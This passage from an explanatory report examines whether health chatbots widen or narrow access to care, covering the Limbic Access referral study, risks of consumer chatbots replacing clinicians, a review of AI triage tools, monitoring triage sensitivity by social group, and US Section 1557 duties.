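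Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger field study with a comparison group, reported in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*. They studied Limbic Access, a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, England's programme for anxiety and depression. People can refer themselves to the programme without seeing a doctor. The chatbot collects their details, takes them through standard symptom questionnaires and passes the answers to a clinician. The researchers compared 14 services that introduced it with 14 similar services that used online forms, over the three months before and after each launch. The study covered about 129,400 referrals.

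Habicht and colleagues reported that referrals rose by 15% with the chatbot and 6% without it. According to The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a review of the version published in 2024, referrals in the chatbot services rose from 30,690 to 36,070, which is 17.5%. The 15% figure appears to come from dividing the increase by the later total instead of the earlier one, so the study seems to have slightly understated its main result.

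| Group in the 2024 version | Change with the chatbot | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| All referrals, calculated from the counts | +17.5% | +6% |
| Asian or Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black or Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

The team's post, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, gives the same three figures for the chatbot services and a rise of 29% for ethnic minorities overall. The 2023 preprint reported rises of 31% for ethnic minorities and 235% for non-binary people. Its margin of error for non-binary people implies only about 100 referrals before the launch and 330 after it, so the 235% rise is based on a few hundred people. In the preprint, the rises for gay and lesbian people and for people of mixed ethnicity were not significantly larger than those for heterosexual and White people.

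It is less clear that conversation caused the increase. The researchers did not assign the chatbot at random, and services that chose it may have been keener on digital tools. The chatbot also opened automatically on the website, while people often had to look for the form, so some of the increase could have come from referral being easier to find.

Habicht and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the absence of a human, which bisexual people and gender minorities mentioned more often in their feedback. Sin (2024) points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* that the online form had no human either. The feedback also came only from people who had completed a referral, and the comments averaged 51 characters, according to The Mental Elf. In a randomised experiment in the 2024 version, people rated the chatbot above a form, but they were only imagining that they needed therapy.

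Five of the six authors worked for Limbic, which makes the chatbot, and owned shares in it. The sixth was a paid consultant. An earlier study of the same product, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, also had authors who had developed and sold it. These ties are a good reason for an independent study, particularly of why referrals rose. They cast less doubt on the referral counts, which came from public NHS data that anyone can check.

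The extra referrals did not seem to lengthen waits or reduce the share of people who got an assessment. Sin asks what happened after the assessment, since a referral helps only if good treatment follows. She also worries about people who can't or won't refer themselves online, including those with severe symptoms, little money or no internet access. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can bring more people, including people from some underserved groups, to a service staffed by humans.

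### A way into care or a substitute for it

A consumer chatbot may have no such service behind it. *Solidarity or Segregation?* argues that people who lack care will use ChatGPT's health feature in place of a doctor, and that this could worsen inequality. Suppose a patient is stretching out a medicine she can barely afford and asks what would happen if she took a dose eight hours late. The chatbot could correctly tell her that one late dose carries little risk and still do harm, because she may then feel free to keep rationing.

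The paper also cites a survey in which 246 of 564 US respondents had taken antibiotics without a prescription. Their reasons included the cost of seeing a doctor and a lack of insurance or transport. A chatbot could make it easier for such people to treat themselves. The paper warns that politicians may put off investing in clinics if chatbots seem to meet the need. It presents both as plausible risks that research has not yet fully established.

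The case for chatbots is that they cost little and are available when clinics are closed. According to OpenAI figures cited in *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure*, seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours. The paper accepts that chatbots are cheap to expand and can work in many languages, but warns that broadband, devices, digital skills and trust are unevenly spread, so lowering the cost of each contact does not automatically narrow differences in health.

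Which side is right depends on what people would otherwise have done. Even an imperfect chatbot helps Linh if it sends her to hospital when she would have ignored her chest pain, but it harms her if it reassures her when she would have called a nurse. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, chatbots did not help people choose the right level of care. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT's health feature recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in about half of the clear emergencies. These results give little support for replacing care with those versions, but neither study followed patients who had no doctor. A better test would give some of these patients a chatbot, leave others with their usual options, and compare how soon each group got the care it needed.

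*Solidarity or Segregation?* proposes that chatbots connect people to human services, and that nobody use them for triage until they reach an agreed level of accuracy. It also proposes judging chatbots by how far they reduce unmet need, not by how much people use them. The paper acknowledges that a referral can't solve the problems that led someone to ration medicine. A phone number for a clinic with no available appointments would not help Linh either.

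### Four triage studies and no results by group

Digital access to primary care is growing much faster than the evidence about it. Patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, though not all of the systems that handle them use AI.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, October 2026) reviews studies that tested such tools on real patients as they sought care. The database search, which ended in November 2025, found 2,209 records, but only four studies met the strict entry rules, which excluded invented cases and studies of past records. All four tools followed fixed rules, and none used machine learning or a language model.

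The share of patients whom the tools triaged safely ranged from 81% to 97.6%, but the studies defined "safe" differently. The Finnish study with the highest figure counted some advice as safe even though it was less urgent than a nurse's, so it could report 97.6% safe triage alongside 17.2% under-triage. When the reviewers combined three of the studies, they got a safe rate of 91%, but the plausible range of 32% to 99.5% is too wide to be of much use.

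None of the four studies compared triage accuracy between social groups. Three recorded age and sex, one recorded ethnicity and insurance, and none recorded education, disability or language. A Dutch study checked whether age and sex were related to patients' satisfaction and willingness to follow the advice, but not whether they were related to accuracy.

To measure fairness, studies need many more patients who need urgent care, not just more details about each patient. In the American study that recorded ethnicity, only 16 of the patients used to check the tool's emergency advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and the tool had missed two of them. Two errors are too few to compare ethnic groups. Getting enough patients probably means pooling results from many clinics after a tool is released.

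### What to monitor after release

The most important result to track is how often the system recognises an urgent case in each group, known as its sensitivity:

Sensitivity = urgent cases caught ÷ (urgent cases caught + urgent cases missed)

*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for four groups. The last column below adds the 95% range expected from chance alone.

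| Group | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, least deprived areas | 180 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.86–0.94 |
| White, most deprived areas | 150 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.78–0.89 |
| Ethnic minority, least deprived areas | 70 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Ethnic minority, most deprived areas | 55 | 25 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.79 |

The system catches 83% of urgent cases overall, but that figure hides a much lower rate for the last group. The paper suggests investigating whenever the gap between the best and worst groups exceeds 0.05 or any group falls below 0.80, and this system meets both conditions.

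Chance alone can easily set off the first trigger. Even if the true sensitivity were 0.85 in all four groups, samples of this size would show a gap above 0.05 about 70% of the time. The trigger is therefore a reasonable prompt to look more closely but a poor basis for declaring a system unfair. With only 25 missed cases in the worst group, clinicians could read every one and look for a shared cause, such as a phrase the system repeatedly misinterprets. They could also combine several months of data before comparing groups.

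Sensitivity is only as reliable as the record of who needed urgent care. One standard the paper suggests is whether the patient went to an emergency department within 24 to 48 hours. If the system wrongly tells Linh to wait and she has no way to reach a hospital, she is counted as not needing urgent care, and her missed emergency is left out of the calculation. Clinicians should instead review a random sample of conversations from each group, including people the system told to stay at home, and contact some of them to find out what happened.

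The operator should also track false alarms, unfinished conversations, waits for a human, and whether patients reached the care that the system recommended. It should break these down by language, age, disability and type of device as well as by ethnicity and sex. It should also report results separately for each version of the model, because an average across versions could hide a drop in quality. Brodeur's team, for example, switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because of delays.

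A missed emergency should prompt a review straight away, however small the group. If the fault affects one language, the operator can stop giving triage advice in that language and send those patients to a person until it has fixed and retested the system. One technical expert whom Nadarzynski and colleagues interviewed wanted at least three months' warning and a replacement before a clinic switches a chatbot off. That makes sense for a planned closure, but operators can't wait three months to deal with a dangerous fault. A clinician in the same study wanted developers to report safety incidents publicly, as happens with medical devices in the United States.

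### What Section 1557 asks of US clinics

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Under that text, from May 2025, clinics and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure one of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Later amendments or court rulings can change these duties, so a clinic has to check the version in force.

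The duty to look for risky tools fits a formula with an input for race, like the old kidney equation, better than it fits a chatbot. Adam and colleagues' experiment with nursing notes showed that a model can infer race from ordinary words even without such an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a clinic that checked only the list of inputs could miss the problem. The rule does not set a numerical trigger like the 0.05 gap, so each clinic has to choose its own.

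The 2024 text also requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations when accuracy is essential or the material is critical to a patient's access to care. Linh's written discharge instructions would clearly qualify. A clinic would probably find it harder to meet this requirement for a chatbot that replies to her in Vietnamese within seconds.

These duties apply to organisations that receive federal health funding. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public may receive none, so Linh could have less protection under this rule when she asks a consumer chatbot about her chest pain than when she asks her clinic's chatbot.
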